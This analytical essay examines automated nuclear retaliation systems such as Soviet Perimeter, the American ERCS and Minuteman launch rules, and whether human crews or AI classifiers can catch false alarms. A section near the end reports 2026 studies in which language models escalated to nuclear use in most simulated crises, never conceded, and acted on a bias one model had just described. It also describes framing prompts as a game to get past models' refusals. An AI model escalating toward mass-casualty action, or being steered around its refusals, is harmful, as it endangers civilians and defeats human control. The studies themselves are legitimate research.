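If three sensors vote by majority and failed sensors are dropped from the count, two failures leave the last sensor able to raise the alarm alone. Counting failed sensors as votes for "attack" is worse, because two failures would then trigger an alarm even if no sensor has detected an attack. A designer could require a minimum number of working sensors, but then an enemy could prevent retaliation by destroying enough of them.

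According to Barrett, Russia had no working early-warning satellites from 2014 until November 2015. If a rule had required satellites and radars to agree, and had counted missing satellites as "no attack", the system could not have raised an alarm. The Soviet arrangement let radars produce the "missile attack" signal alone, probably under stricter criteria. This is a sensible solution because it excludes the missing sensors but requires stronger evidence from those that remain.

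Barrett also imagines a sensor that is destroyed after it votes. The only Russian satellite in position detects flares near the American missile fields and sends a signal, and then a piece of orbital debris destroys it. The operators have to decide whether the satellite detected a launch and whether someone attacked it, without being able to get a second reading.

Silence on a communications link is evidence of an attack only to the extent that it is more likely during an attack than at other times. Suppose that an attack would cut the link half the time, and that the link has a 1 per cent chance of failing on a calm day. Silence is then 50 times as likely during an attack. If the chance of an attack was one in 1,000, silence raises it to about 5 per cent. But if heavy traffic and cyberattacks in a crisis raise the chance of an ordinary failure to 10 per cent, silence is only five times as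 likely during an attack, and raises the same one-in-1,000 chance to only 0.5 per cent. A crisis may therefore make lost communications weaker evidence of an attack, even as it makes an attack more likely.

People may react the other way. Barrett suggests that the mere existence of cyberweapons and electromagnetic-pulse weapons could lead Perimeter's operators to read a communications failure as the start of an American attack. He proposes that the United States consider not developing pulse weapons that seem aimed at Russian command links.

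A system can at least distinguish a dead sensor from a working one that has nothing to report, provided each sensor regularly signals that it is working. This distinction mattered in 1979 and 1980, when the most useful evidence was that working satellites and radars showed no missiles. NORAD's filler messages did this for its communication lines, but they were also the source of the 1980 alarm, which is a good reason to make such signals as unlike an attack warning as possible.

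### RAND's fault tree for a false Perimeter launch

Most accounts describe Perimeter as needing two signs of attack, lost contact with the leadership and nuclear explosions, which resembles a two-of-two vote. Barrett's fault tree for RAND shows how both signs could be false. In a fault tree, probabilities multiply at an AND gate, where every input must occur, and small probabilities roughly add at an OR gate, where any one input is enough.

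| Event | Gate | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Perimeter launches by mistake | AND | A working Perimeter exists. Leaders perceive a crisis. They activate the system. It registers false signs of an American attack. The operator lets the launch proceed |
| False signs of attack | AND | Command links fail at about the time of an apparent nuclear explosion. There is an apparent nuclear explosion near Moscow |
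| Command links fail at the wrong time | AND | A cyberattack, a crime or a technical accident cuts the links. The failure comes close in time to the apparent explosion |
| Apparent nuclear explosion near Moscow | OR | A meteoroid strike that resembles an attack. A terrorist nuclear attack that resembles an American one |
| Meteoroid strike resembling an attack | AND | A meteoroid strikes near Moscow. Its effects look like those of a nuclear attack |
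| Terrorist attack resembling an American one | AND | Terrorists explode a nuclear weapon near Moscow. Its effects look like those of an American attack |

The first gate is reassuring because either the leaders or the operator can prevent the launch by refusing. The second gate, which requires both explosions and lost links, offers less protection than it seems to because one event can cause both. In the tree, the lost links have a separate cause, such as a technical accident. If the links were down for unrelated reasons one hour in every thousand, a meteoroid would have only a one in 1,000 chance of exploding while they were down. But a nuclear bomb near Moscow might cut the links nine times out of ten, so the second sign adds almost no protection against a false alarm caused by terrorism. In Barrett's own scenario, a terrorist bomb near Moscow produces both signs.

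The OR gate has only two inputs, so the tree gives too favourable a picture. Barrett discusses an attack by a third country in the text but leaves it out of the diagram. The diagram also omits detector faults and test data that leak into the live system, although causes of this kind set off the American alarms of 1979 and 1980. A fault tree can include only the causes that its author thought of. Barrett is probably right not to put numbers on the gates.

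### Could a trained classifier do better?

A voting rule discards information because it counts a sensor that has barely crossed its threshold as much as one with a long, clear track. Software can instead combine raw data from all the sensors, such as heat, speed, altitude and timing, into a single score for how much the data look like an attack. Engineers call this sensor fusion. The software learns from labelled examples how to weigh the data. In principle, a well-trained classifier of this kind could have fewer false alarms than any vote and miss no more attacks.

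Peck reported in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) that the Pentagon was looking for AI to sort out confusing missile-defence data. Agahi describes Northrop Grumman's work for the Space Force on machine-learning software that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to rule out false missile tracks. Saltini and colleagues write that American warning systems now raise alerts when data cross preset thresholds, and they expect AI fusion to reduce false positives and speed up confirmation. They infer this from official statements and research papers, not from tests on warning data.

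Such tests would be hard to do, however capable the software, because nobody has a recording of a large nuclear missile attack. The attacks in the training data would have to come from test launches and simulations. A classifier trained on simulations might do badly on a real attack that looked different. It might also give its highest score to a simulation that had leaked into the live system, as one did in November 1979, because it would have learned to recognise simulated attacks.

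False alarms are easier to study but still rare. If a system runs for *N* days without a false alarm, testers can be about 95 per cent confident that its true rate is below 3 ÷ *N* a day. Confirming the two-of-three rule's 0.03 per cent would therefore take about 10,000 days without a false alarm, or 27 years. Confirming the 0.0001 per cent of three-of-three would take more than 8,000 years. The voting rule is also hard to test, because although a year or so of records is enough to check each sensor's 1 per cent, checking that the sensors are independent takes far longer. With a vote, engineers can at least look for shared cables and software, while a classifier may have weaknesses that a diagram of its parts would not show.

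A fused score is also harder to question than a vote. When a two-of-three vote raises an alarm, an officer can see which two sensors reported an attack and call the operators of the third. A fused score of 93 per cent gives the officer much less to check. In June 1980, officers were suspicious of the warning partly because their displays contradicted one another. Software that combined the data into one consistent picture might have hidden those contradictions. Designers could keep the separate displays alongside the score, but officers would then have more to read in a few minutes.

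Shared errors are the most serious problem. Fusion sends all the data through one program, which becomes another common cause of error. Counting the classifier as an extra vote doesn't help much, because it relies on the same sensors as the other votes. Two classifiers from different companies may also make the same mistakes if they were trained on the same simulations.

Agahi points out that a classifier may lack the political and military context needed to judge whether a launch is a real threat. A newer system could also use intelligence reports and news to estimate the chance of an attack before any alarm. That would correct a weakness of fixed voting rules. But if the reports reflected the leaders' own fears, as they did in the KGB's VRYAN program, both the software and the people supposed to check it would become more likely to treat an alarm as real at the same time.

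AI seems more promising as a check on the vote than as a replacement for it. Agahi describes software that looks for unusual sensor readings that could indicate faulty equipment. It is meant to catch the errors that voting cannot remove. Suppose such software could block a two-of-three alarm but never raise one. If it caught half of the shared faults and wrongly blocked 5 per cent of real alarms, the chance that an alarm was real would rise from 56 to 64 per cent, and the share of attacks missed would rise from 2.8 to 7.7 per cent. Requiring all three sensors to agree instead would raise the chance that an alarm was real to only 59 per cent and miss 27.1 per cent of attacks.

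## What changes if the machine only passes on orders or authority?

Voting rules and classifiers can misclassify a fault as an attack because they assess the evidence. A relay doesn't assess evidence, and it leaves the decision to retaliate to a person. Who that person is and how much they know depend on what the relay sends and where.

### Orders, authority and direct firing

Writers on Perimeter and its American counterpart often treat three designs as one. An order relay transmits an order that a leader has already issued, so that it reaches crews who would otherwise not hear it. A transfer of authority tells an officer that the decision is now theirs and supplies any release codes they lack, but it carries no order. Direct firing sends the launch command straight to the missiles, which fire without any action by their crews.

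| Design | Who makes the last decision | Who can still refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Order relay | The leader who gave the order | The crews who receive it |
| Transfer of authority | The officer who receives it | That officer |
| Direct firing | Whoever starts the transmission | Nobody at the missiles |

A state can combine these designs. In Hoffman's account of Perimeter, authority passes to three officers in a bunker, who make the last decision. The command rockets they launch then fire the missiles directly, without any decision by the missile crews. In Blair's more automatic version, the last real decision is the order to arm the system.

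### The American rocket system

Strategic Air Command asked for the Emergency Rocket Communications System (ERCS) in September 1961. The command wanted a better way to reach its bombers in wartime, according to Hill Air Force Base's *ERCS System*. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Emergency Rocket Communications System* describes a rocket with two radio transmitters that broadcast a coded attack order for up to 30 minutes to bombers and ground forces within line of sight. Staff recorded the orders in advance.

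The transmitters used radio signals that travel in nearly straight lines, so a higher transmitter could reach more distant receivers. The horizon is about 360 kilometres away for an aircraft at an altitude of 10 kilometres, and about 3,400 kilometres away for a rocket at 1,000 kilometres.

The fullest history is The War Zone's *This ICBM-Launched Satellite Could Transmit Nuclear Codes When Nothing Else Was Left*. The first version used small rockets at three sites in Nebraska and became operational in July 1963. The rockets stood above ground around Omaha, where Strategic Air Command had its headquarters, so an attack on the headquarters might also have destroyed the back-up. In 1967 the Air Force moved the system to Minuteman II missiles in hardened silos in Missouri. Air Force summaries differ on whether the Minuteman version began with six missiles or ten.

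Crews in specially equipped launch centres could load the message and launch the rocket. Crews aboard EC-135 command aircraft could also launch it, as an April 1967 test showed. In a 1974 test, the American command in the Pacific received the message clearly for 22 minutes.

ERCS operated only if someone decided to use it. It is less clear whether it could have launched missiles whose crews were dead. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger* says its writer "would imagine" that back-up equipment in the silos would have received the code and launched the missiles. The official summaries mention only orders to units. FAS's *Emergency Rocket Communications System (ERCS)* describes a link between command posts and launch control centres, where crews would have been on duty. ERCS was therefore mainly, and perhaps only, a way to relay orders.

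The Air Force shut down ERCS in 1991. According to the museum, secure communications satellites had made it unnecessary. A satellite can carry a new message at any time, whereas the rocket could send only what its crew had loaded. But the date also fits President George H. W. Bush's decision that September to take 450 Minuteman II missiles off alert. ERCS used the same type of missile, so keeping it would have meant maintaining a few of them just for ERCS. Satellites didn't replace everything ERCS offered, because they are already in orbit and therefore easier to attack in advance than a rocket in a silo.

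### Soviet command rockets and the test of November 1984

The Soviet command rockets could launch silo missiles without their crews, as well as carry orders to crews. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the rockets would fly over the missile fields and transmit the launch order and release codes continuously for 20 to 50 minutes. Submarines and bombers could probably receive the signal too, directly or through relay stations. Blair writes that even mobile missiles on trucks would fire automatically.

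Blair's main evidence is an exercise on 13 November 1984, which went as follows:

1. The General Staff sent its arming message from Leningrad to the radio station near Moscow.
2. The station sent a launch order to a command rocket, a version of the SS-20 missile, at the Kapustin Yar test site.
3. The rocket flew automatically to within radio range of SS-18 missiles in Kazakhstan and relayed the order from space.
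4. One SS-18 left its silo and flew towards a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula, in the Soviet Far East.

American intelligence tracked two launches 40 minutes apart and saw nothing remarkable in them. Smith (2009) gives the same date, places and interval in *The Dead Hand*, but probably took them from Blair, directly or indirectly.

The 40-minute interval is a little odd. Blair says the command rockets fly for 30 minutes, so one launched 40 minutes before the SS-18 should already have come down. A 50-minute flight, the chapter's upper figure, would explain the interval, as would a delay between the SS-18 receiving the order and launching.

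The exercise showed that a rocket could carry an order to a distant silo and fire the missile in it. It is much weaker evidence about how the radio station would have behaved in a war, because there had been no nuclear explosions and the General Staff was running the exercise. Someone presumably simulated the signs of an attack or skipped that step, but Blair does not say which.

The Soviet Union developed other relays besides command rockets. A Russian news report translated in Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* describes a larger system called Link, which included silo-based and mobile command rockets, airborne command posts and radio relay aircraft. In a crisis, the head of state, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff would each have boarded a separate command aircraft. If one of those aircraft survived, someone entitled to give the order would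 still have been able to send it, so the state would not have needed to transfer authority.

A relay cannot replace the missiles that an attack destroys. In the same report, Viktor Yesin, the former missile forces chief of staff, said that by the time Perimeter was working, Russia would have "few means remaining" and could launch only what had survived.

### Launch votes in the Minuteman force

When an order goes to crews instead of directly to missiles, requiring more than one crew to act is a safeguard. The American Minuteman force uses a rule of this kind, which is much like a vote among sensors except that people cast the votes.

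*The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article by Wiese, describes how crews launch a missile. A code first enables the missile, which an officer compares to cocking a pistol. The two members of a crew must then turn keys and switches at the same moment, which sends one launch vote. The missile normally needs votes from two separate crews. According to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, the second vote can come from another launch centre or from an airborne command post. A crew can also try to inhibit a launch, but several other centres together can override it.

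Requiring two crews to vote for a launch protects well against a rogue crew but poorly against a mistaken order. Suppose, for illustration, that five centres control the same missiles and their crews decide independently. If each crew has a one in 1,000 chance of attempting an unauthorised launch, the chance that at least two attempt it together is about one in 100,000. But if the president orders a launch because of a false alarm, and each crew has an even chance of refusing, at least two crews would still vote to launch 81 per cent of the time. Requiring all five to agree would cut that to 3 per cent, but one dead or unwilling crew could then block a genuine order.

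The Air Force accepts this imbalance deliberately. Its screening programme aims to remove both people who might launch without an order and people who might not turn their keys when ordered. Crews are expected to check whether an order is authentic, but not whether the attack is real.

### Timers that open silos to aircraft

If an attack killed the crews on the ground, the two-crew rule would make retaliation fail, so the Minuteman force has a second way to launch. An aircraft with the Airborne Launch Control System can radio a launch command directly to the silos.

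Normally the missiles take commands from the ground. Several times a day, the crews must answer a prompt from the equipment to show they are still on duty. If nobody answers in time, the missiles begin to accept commands from the aircraft. In 2020 an Air Force magazine made this sound like an American Dead Hand, and The War Zone published a correction. The missiles still need a valid launch code from outside. Robert Hopkins, a retired Air Force pilot and historian, added that any other launch centre can answer the prompt, and that a missed answer leads only to further inquiries.

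In the Minuteman system, the timer responds to silence by changing who can command the missile, but someone must still order the launch. Under default launch with veto, as in the Soviet countdown that officials rejected, silence itself would have caused a launch. If a faulty cable makes a healthy Minuteman crew appear dead, people on an aircraft can command the missile too, but the fault leads to a launch only if they also act.

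Officers told Wiese that the missile complex is normally self-contained and has no connection to outside computers. A silo loses some of that protection when it starts accepting radio commands, which happens when its own crews may be unable to notice a problem. Security then depends more on the launch code.

The route also requires an available aircraft. Hopkins wrote in 2020 that no airborne command posts were flying in ordinary times. This makes an accidental launch by this route very unlikely, but in a surprise attack an aircraft would have to take off before it could issue any commands.

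### Authority that changes hands

The United States also transferred authority, but mostly through written instructions. According to Blair (2014), declassified documents show that successive presidents gave senior and mid-ranking generals and admirals conditional authority to launch. The conditions, which resembled Perimeter's, were lost contact with the national leadership and signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Blair wrote in 1993 that such arrangements had existed from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s and presumably still existed.

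Blair argues that the Soviet Union avoided this kind of delegation because its political culture required control from the top, and that it built the Dead Hand instead. This slightly overstates the contrast, because in the 2001 chapter a back-up command centre could act only if the supreme commander had authorised it in advance, which is also a form of delegation. But that authorisation was probably for one crisis, while an American commander could hold a standing instruction for years.

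A machine has the advantage that it can keep the release codes locked until its instruments register the required conditions, whereas an officer with a letter in a safe can open it at any time and must decide alone whether the conditions hold. But if the instruments are wrong, an officer could receive authority while the leaders are still alive. Two people could then hold the power to launch without either knowing about the other.

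Contact is lost often enough to make this a realistic worry. Blair reports in *The Plight of the Russian Military and Nuclear Control* that thieves stealing communications cable for its metal disrupted operations at some Russian nuclear facilities seven times in the autumn of 1996. He also cites reports that command equipment sometimes switched itself to combat mode for no apparent reason. Neither fault could have met all of Perimeter's conditions, but both show that ordinary decay can produce some of the same signs as a crisis.

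Blair's paper, from the late 1990s, also describes a use for Perimeter while the leaders are still alive. The General Staff could activate it if the leaders could not get a clear picture of an apparent attack or failed to authorise retaliation in time. On that account, authority might pass to a bunker crew because a president was hesitating, though hesitation may be the right response to an ambiguous warning.

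### Release codes in more places

To send a valid order after the leaders are dead, a relay needs the release codes or some way to obtain them. Storing the codes at more sites makes it likelier that one survives, and also that someone misuses them. Suppose that each site has an even chance of surviving an attack, and that there is a one in 1,000 chance each year that someone there misuses its codes. The designer can let any site send an order alone or require two sites to cooperate:

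| Sites | Rule | No valid order after an attack | Misuse in a given year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One is enough | 50% | 0.1% |
| 5 | One is enough | 3% | 0.5% |
| 5 | Two must cooperate | 19% | 0.001% |
| 10 | One is enough | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 | Two must cooperate | 1% | 0.005% |

Ten sites with a two-site rule look excellent only if the sites fail independently. A coup or a mutiny among senior officers could affect all of them at once. Splitting codes between two military bunkers does little if the same general commands both. According to Blair, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff held the power to launch for three days during the August 1991 coup against Gorbachev. Blair also cites a CIA warning that the codes may have been spread fairly widely among alternative command centres, and that some submarine crews may have been able to launch without them.

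### When the crews are bypassed

Direct firing removes the people who could steal a missile or refuse an order. According to Blair, the Soviet General Staff could launch the land-based missiles itself from its war rooms, without a command rocket, or it could send codes to commanders in the field. In the early 1980s, Soviet engineers also tested a link that would have let the political leaders bypass the General Staff and fire some of the missiles themselves. The link was meant to save a few minutes if American Pershing II missiles were on their way.

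A person still gives the order in each of these arrangements, so a state could truthfully claim that a human controls the launch. But when an order passes through many crews, each has a chance to notice that something is wrong, for example that the order came on a day when nothing else suggested a war. With direct firing, one mistaken person or one corrupted message is enough to cause a launch, because the missile's equipment can check whether a code is correct but not whether the order makes sense.

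The American airborne system also bypasses ground crews, and Wiese's article presents it as a remedy if all of them were "compromised in some way". It bypasses them whether they are dead, disloyal or refusing for good reasons, because the missile cannot detect the difference.

### Old orders and orders that nobody can recall

An order relay can deliver an order after the reason for it no longer holds. Suppose a president orders retaliation at noon, and a command post launches a relay rocket at 12:10 after losing its other links. If the rocket transmits for 30 minutes, a bomber crew could receive the order as late as 12:40. By then the president might have learned that the first explosion was an accident, or that a different country was responsible. If the rocket transmitted for 50 minutes, the order could be an hour old when the crew received it.

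Recording the orders in advance makes this worse. ERCS messages directed forces to carry out prepared attack options, some of them limited. A leader can send a recorded order quickly, but if none fits the situation, the leader must choose the closest one. A designer could give each order an expiry time, after which crews would ignore it. But the crews most likely to receive an order late are those whose ordinary links have failed, and the relay exists to reach them.

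Even if leaders learn of a mistake in time, they may be unable to correct it. Once American crews have received and validated a launch order, "there is no going back", according to The War Zone's *America's Cold War Doomsday Satellite*. Cancelling a missile launch could help only for a very short time. A bomber takes hours to reach its target, so a recall message could still work if the crew receives it and accepts it as genuine.

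Both superpowers put far more effort into making sure that orders to attack got through than orders to stop. The Soviet Union had reserve command posts and channels, and American planners built back-ups for their back-ups. The official summaries of the American Emergency Rocket Communications System (ERCS) describe recorded orders to attack but mention none to stop.

Suppose, for illustration, that a launch order can travel by any of five channels but a cancellation by only one, and that each channel has a 50 per cent chance of surviving. The order would get through 97 per cent of the time and the cancellation 50 per cent. If the leaders cancelled the order, the forces would receive the order but not the cancellation in nearly half of all cases.

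The obvious remedy is to send cancellations by every channel that can carry an order, and to keep a command rocket in reserve to transmit them. This would help with bombers and with crews who had not yet turned their keys. It would do little about silo missiles that fire on receiving the first signal, because they would probably have left before a second rocket was in range. More channels would also give an enemy more ways to send a false cancellation. General Power raised the same objection to destroying missiles in flight. Designers could make cancellations as hard to forge as launch orders, but leaders would then need working codes and equipment to send them, and an attack may have destroyed both.

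### Plans to renew these systems

Russia has been replacing its command rockets. It appears to have tested a new one, the Sirena-M, in June 2022, according to Podvig's website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022). The Sirena-M is based on the modern Yars missile and was to replace older missiles at Yurya, a base in western Russia, and begin operating by 2025. The site also reported that images from August 2022 already showed signs of the new missile's arrival. These developments make it hard to accept a retired colonel's claim, quoted by Russian Defense Policy, that Russia took Perimeter off duty in June 1995. The colonel may have meant only the silo-based rockets.

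A new rocket makes an order more likely to reach the missiles but does not show who would give that order. The same is true of the work on the Urals bunker that became public in 2026.

The United States has not announced a successor to ERCS and relies on aircraft and satellites. In May 2026, Cortino and Murphy still listed the E-6B, the aircraft that can command the silos, among the surviving command posts. They warn that the Pentagon is moving nuclear communications onto internet-like networks that may not have been tested in every kind of damaged environment. Such networks could in principle carry a cancellation as easily as an order, but they give an attacker more to interfere with.

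The Navy plans to retire the E-6B. In 2023, The War Zone reported that its replacement would relay orders to submarines but would not carry the equipment for launching land-based missiles, and that the Air Force had not explained how it would continue that role. If the E-6B retires before another aircraft takes over, a silo that lost contact with its ground crews would accept commands from the air, but no aircraft could send them.

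## Can a duty crew catch a false alarm?

When a relay passes launch authority to a bunker, the officers there become the last people who can stop a false launch. Accounts differ over how much freedom Perimeter's officers had to refuse a launch. Even complete freedom would help only if they could tell a false alarm from a real attack.

### What a refusal is worth

Suppose a crew refuses to launch on a share *a* of false alarms and a share *b* of real ones. This reduces false launches by *a* and retaliation by *b*. The crew adds judgment only if *a* is larger than *b*. If the two are equal, a machine that refuses at random equally often could produce the same result.

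To keep the counting easy, imagine a system that raises 100 alarms, 60 of them false.

| Crew | *a* | *b* | False launches | Retaliations | Share of launches that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always launches | 0% | 0% | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Refuses half of all alarms at random | 50% | 50% | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| Well informed | 80% | 10% | 12 | 36 | 25% |
| Well informed, but follows the machine half the time | 40% | 5% | 36 | 38 | 49% |
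| Misled | 20% | 40% | 48 | 24 | 67% |

The crew that refuses at random prevents 30 false launches. This may be a success if a false launch is much worse than a failed retaliation, but in that case refusing every alarm would be better still, and the state should switch the system off.

A false alarm could mislead a duty crew because some false alarms look more convincing than a real attack would. In 1979, exercise data that leaked into NORAD's computers showed a large attack in detail. But in a real attack, a crew in a bunker might receive only a few fragments of data from damaged sensors.

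The crew can be more likely to refuse to launch on a false alarm (*a*) than on a real one (*b*) only if it has information that the machine lacks or does not use. Courage and conscience cannot replace that information. For example, an officer who thinks that revenge is pointless will refuse whether the alarm is real or false, which raises both *a* and *b*.

The share of false alarms the crew catches also depends on which ones the earlier checks let through. Suppose that 90 of 100 false alarms are crude computer faults and 10 are convincing, and that the crew catches nine in ten of the crude ones and one in ten of the convincing ones. On its own, the crew catches 82 of the 100. If a detonation rule first blocks all 90 crude ones, the crew catches only one of the remaining 10, leaving nine false launches. An analyst who multiplied the 10 per cent that pass the rule by the 18 per cent that the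 crew misses on its own would have expected fewer than two.

### The official near Moscow

Barrett's RAND scenario, in which terrorist bombs explode near Washington and then Moscow, is a hard case for this test. Russia has been on nuclear alert for two days, and the official in Perimeter's bunker has felt the Moscow explosion but does not know about the one near Washington. The Moscow bomb also cuts ordinary radio and television reception, but some of the bunker's links to the weapons survive. In the scenario, the official has an hour in which to launch and receives no further information.

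If the detectors reported an explosion but the ground stayed still, the official would have good reason to suspect a detector error. But a terrorist's bomb and an American warhead would produce the same tremor, dead lines and console message, so the official would refuse to launch equally often after either one. The chance to refuse therefore makes a mistaken launch after a terrorist bomb less likely, but it also makes retaliation for a real attack less likely by the same proportion.

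The hour could still be useful, because an American attack would probably involve more than one warhead. Suppose the bunker would detect a second explosion within the hour in 90 per cent of real attacks, but after only 1 per cent of lone terrorist bombs. An official who waited for a second explosion would refuse 99 per cent of the false alarms and 10 per cent of the real ones. If the bunker or its instruments also had a 25 per cent chance of not surviving the wait, *b* would rise to about 33 per cent.

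This requires the official to consider terrorism after two days of preparing for an American attack. Barrett hopes that operators would consider other attackers, including third countries, but cites no evidence that their training covers such attackers.

### What Petrov had

Stanislav Petrov's position in September 1983 was very different from that of a duty crew in a partially automated retaliation system, although people often cite him as proof that a human in the sequence makes automation safe.

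| | Petrov, 1983 | The official in RAND's scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Report from the machine | Five missiles, with the highest confidence | All conditions for retaliation met |
| Other evidence | Ground radars, which should have shown real missiles a few minutes later | The felt blast, which comes from the same event |
| Knowledge of the system | An engineer who knew that it was new and doubted its reliability | Possibly a defence official who moved in when the crisis began |
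| Contact with others | Could speak to his superiors | None with headquarters |
| Time | Minutes | An hour |
| Task | Pass on or dismiss a warning | Launch or not |

The official has more time than Petrov had but fewer ways to use it to check the alarm. Petrov could wait for the radar data, which showed no missiles. He also doubted that a war would begin with only five missiles. Nobody had written that reasoning into the software, though a programmer could have.

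The case shows that a person can do better than a warning system by using knowledge that its designers left out, but not how often that happens. One success in one attempt is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with officers catching as few as 5 per cent of false alarms. Adding five American alarms that officers dismissed (two in October 1962, one in November 1979 and two in June 1980) makes the record six out of six and raises that lower limit to 61 per cent. However, the calculation treats the six alarms as equally hard to catch, and all of these officers could consult other sensors or wait to see whether a missile landed.

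There is no comparable evidence about *b*, because no nuclear-armed state has suffered a nuclear attack. Petrov's argument about five missiles would also have led him to dismiss a real five-missile decapitation strike. Another officer with the same evidence might have passed on the false warning.

Yarynich, who visited Perimeter's bunkers in the early 1980s, and Hoffman, who came to know him while researching a book, both thought that the system's officers had a real decision to make. This doesn't imply that the officers would have decided well, and Hoffman's obituary of Yarynich in West Hawaii Today doesn't include either man's prediction of what they would have decided. Yarynich did come to fear an accidental or mistaken launch, but his concern was the practice of keeping missiles ready to fire within minutes.

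### How readily do people follow a machine?

Even a crew with good information may fail to use it because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports the largest experiment on this bias in a military setting. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries had seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft as friendly or hostile from a partly or wholly obscured picture.

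After five practice rounds, each participant judged ten aircraft. In most rounds, they then received advice, which was sometimes wrong, and had the chance to change their answer. Participants were told the advice came from either an AI or a human analyst, who had either finished extensive testing and training or was still going through it. They changed their answer 23 per cent of the time.

People with a moderate background in AI were the most willing to follow its advice. They switched their answers 25 per cent of the time after receiving it, compared with about 20 per cent for people with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. People who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score.

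Some of the switches corrected a real mistake, so these figures are not rates of mistaken deference. The participants were also ordinary adults with nothing at stake. Still, the results are a reason to staff a bunker with people who know how its equipment fails. They also suggest that people don't defer only to machines, since participants followed the fully trained human analyst more often than the fully tested AI.

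People can also trust a machine too little. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that participants gave AI predictions too little weight, mostly because they overrated their own information. Yet participants also made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy in the experiment was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and to give people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. That policy works for fact-checking, where a confident error does little harm. In the 1983 false alarm, it would have let the satellite system decide, because the system's confidence was at the highest level.

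The order in which people see the evidence may also matter. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a presentation on nuclear safety review, warns that reviewers work differently once they routinely see the AI's output before forming their own view. They may also take the absence of a warning as evidence that nothing is wrong, when the system may be unable to detect the problem. A duty crew that made this second mistake during a real attack would fail to retaliate.

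Operators can miss errors when they have too little work as well as too much. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that an operator who must approve a thousand targeting recommendations in a day is rubber-stamping them. A bunker crew has plenty of attention to give each alarm, but it may serve for decades without seeing a genuine one, so it gets no practice at telling genuine alarms from false ones.

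In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Slovic and Lin (2026) add that accurate information does not guarantee a sensible decision. They describe a survey in which nearly 3,000 American adults considered an imaginary ground war with Iran. In the scenario, the United States could win on the ground, or end the war sooner with a nuclear strike on a city and lose no more troops. Support for the strike was 31.6 per cent when it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6 per cent when it would kill 2 million.

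When respondents saw both strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1 per cent, but support for using one or the other rose to 40 per cent because the smaller strike looked moderate by comparison. For a crew, this kind of numbing would probably lower *a* and *b* together, since a launch would kill the same number of people whether the alarm is real or false. The survey result is also a reason to be careful about offering a crew a menu of strikes.

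### Could a language model do the crew's job?

Three studies from 2026 tested how language models behave when they must choose whether to use nuclear weapons. The results are not encouraging for a state that distrusts its officers and might consider replacing them with an AI model.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play opposing national leaders in 21 simulated crises. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. No model made a concession, even when losing. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

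In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 wrote that time pressure might bias it towards worst-case interpretations. Six turns later it ordered a series of tactical nuclear strikes. A model may still act on a bias that it can describe. A bunker crew would also face a deadline.

A model may also give different answers to the same evidence. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 nuclear policy scenarios, varying the countries and wording and asking every question five times. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. These were judgment calls with no correct answer, and the study did not test whether human experts would be more consistent. But a crew that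 answers the same alarm differently from one run to the next is partly choosing at random, which brings *a* and *b* closer together.

The language a model reasons in can change its decision too. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a country that could destroy a rival without risk of retaliation. In a version where the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of 30 runs in English and in none of 30 in Japanese. With the English prompt, adding an instruction to reason in English raised the rate to 93 per cent, while an instruction to reason in Japanese produced a rate of 37 per cent. Four of the other models launched in at least 83 per cent of runs in every language and scenario.

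Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. A model that always refuses would be useless as a duty crew, since its *a* and *b* would both be 100 per cent.

None of these studies tested whether a model could tell a false alarm from a real attack, so none of them measures *a* or *b*. Newer models may also behave differently. One practical advantage of a model over officers is that engineers could run it through many thousands of simulated alarms and measure how often it was right. It would still have only the sensor data to go on. And if a state put the same model in every bunker, the same mistake could occur in all of them at once.

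### What would improve the check?

The most valuable addition is information from outside the system that raised the alarm. In RAND's scenario, the official might have learned of the explosion near Washington from a working radio that picked up foreign news. Lin (2025), in *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, a set of slides for a Pugwash conference, raises the same problem for a president who is "in the loop" but informed only by AI-driven screens, and asks what being in the loop then means.

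An outside check caught a false alarm during the 2026 war with Iran. According to a CNN report excerpted in nuclear-news' *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), an American intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel were preparing to board it, and aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked into the report and found that an analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. The officials had time to investigate and access to people who knew where the claim came from, both of which a duty crew in a sealed bunker would lack.

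To address Stein's worry, designers could also have the crew record its own reading of the raw signs before the console shows a conclusion. Training could include convincing alarms that turn out to be false. Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier research in which people who had seen an AI fail trusted it less afterwards, even when it was normally reliable. Too much of this training would raise *b* as well.

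More time helps only if new evidence can arrive while the crew waits. A mandatory pause before launch would therefore be worthwhile only in a bunker with working seismic sensors or a link to another command post.

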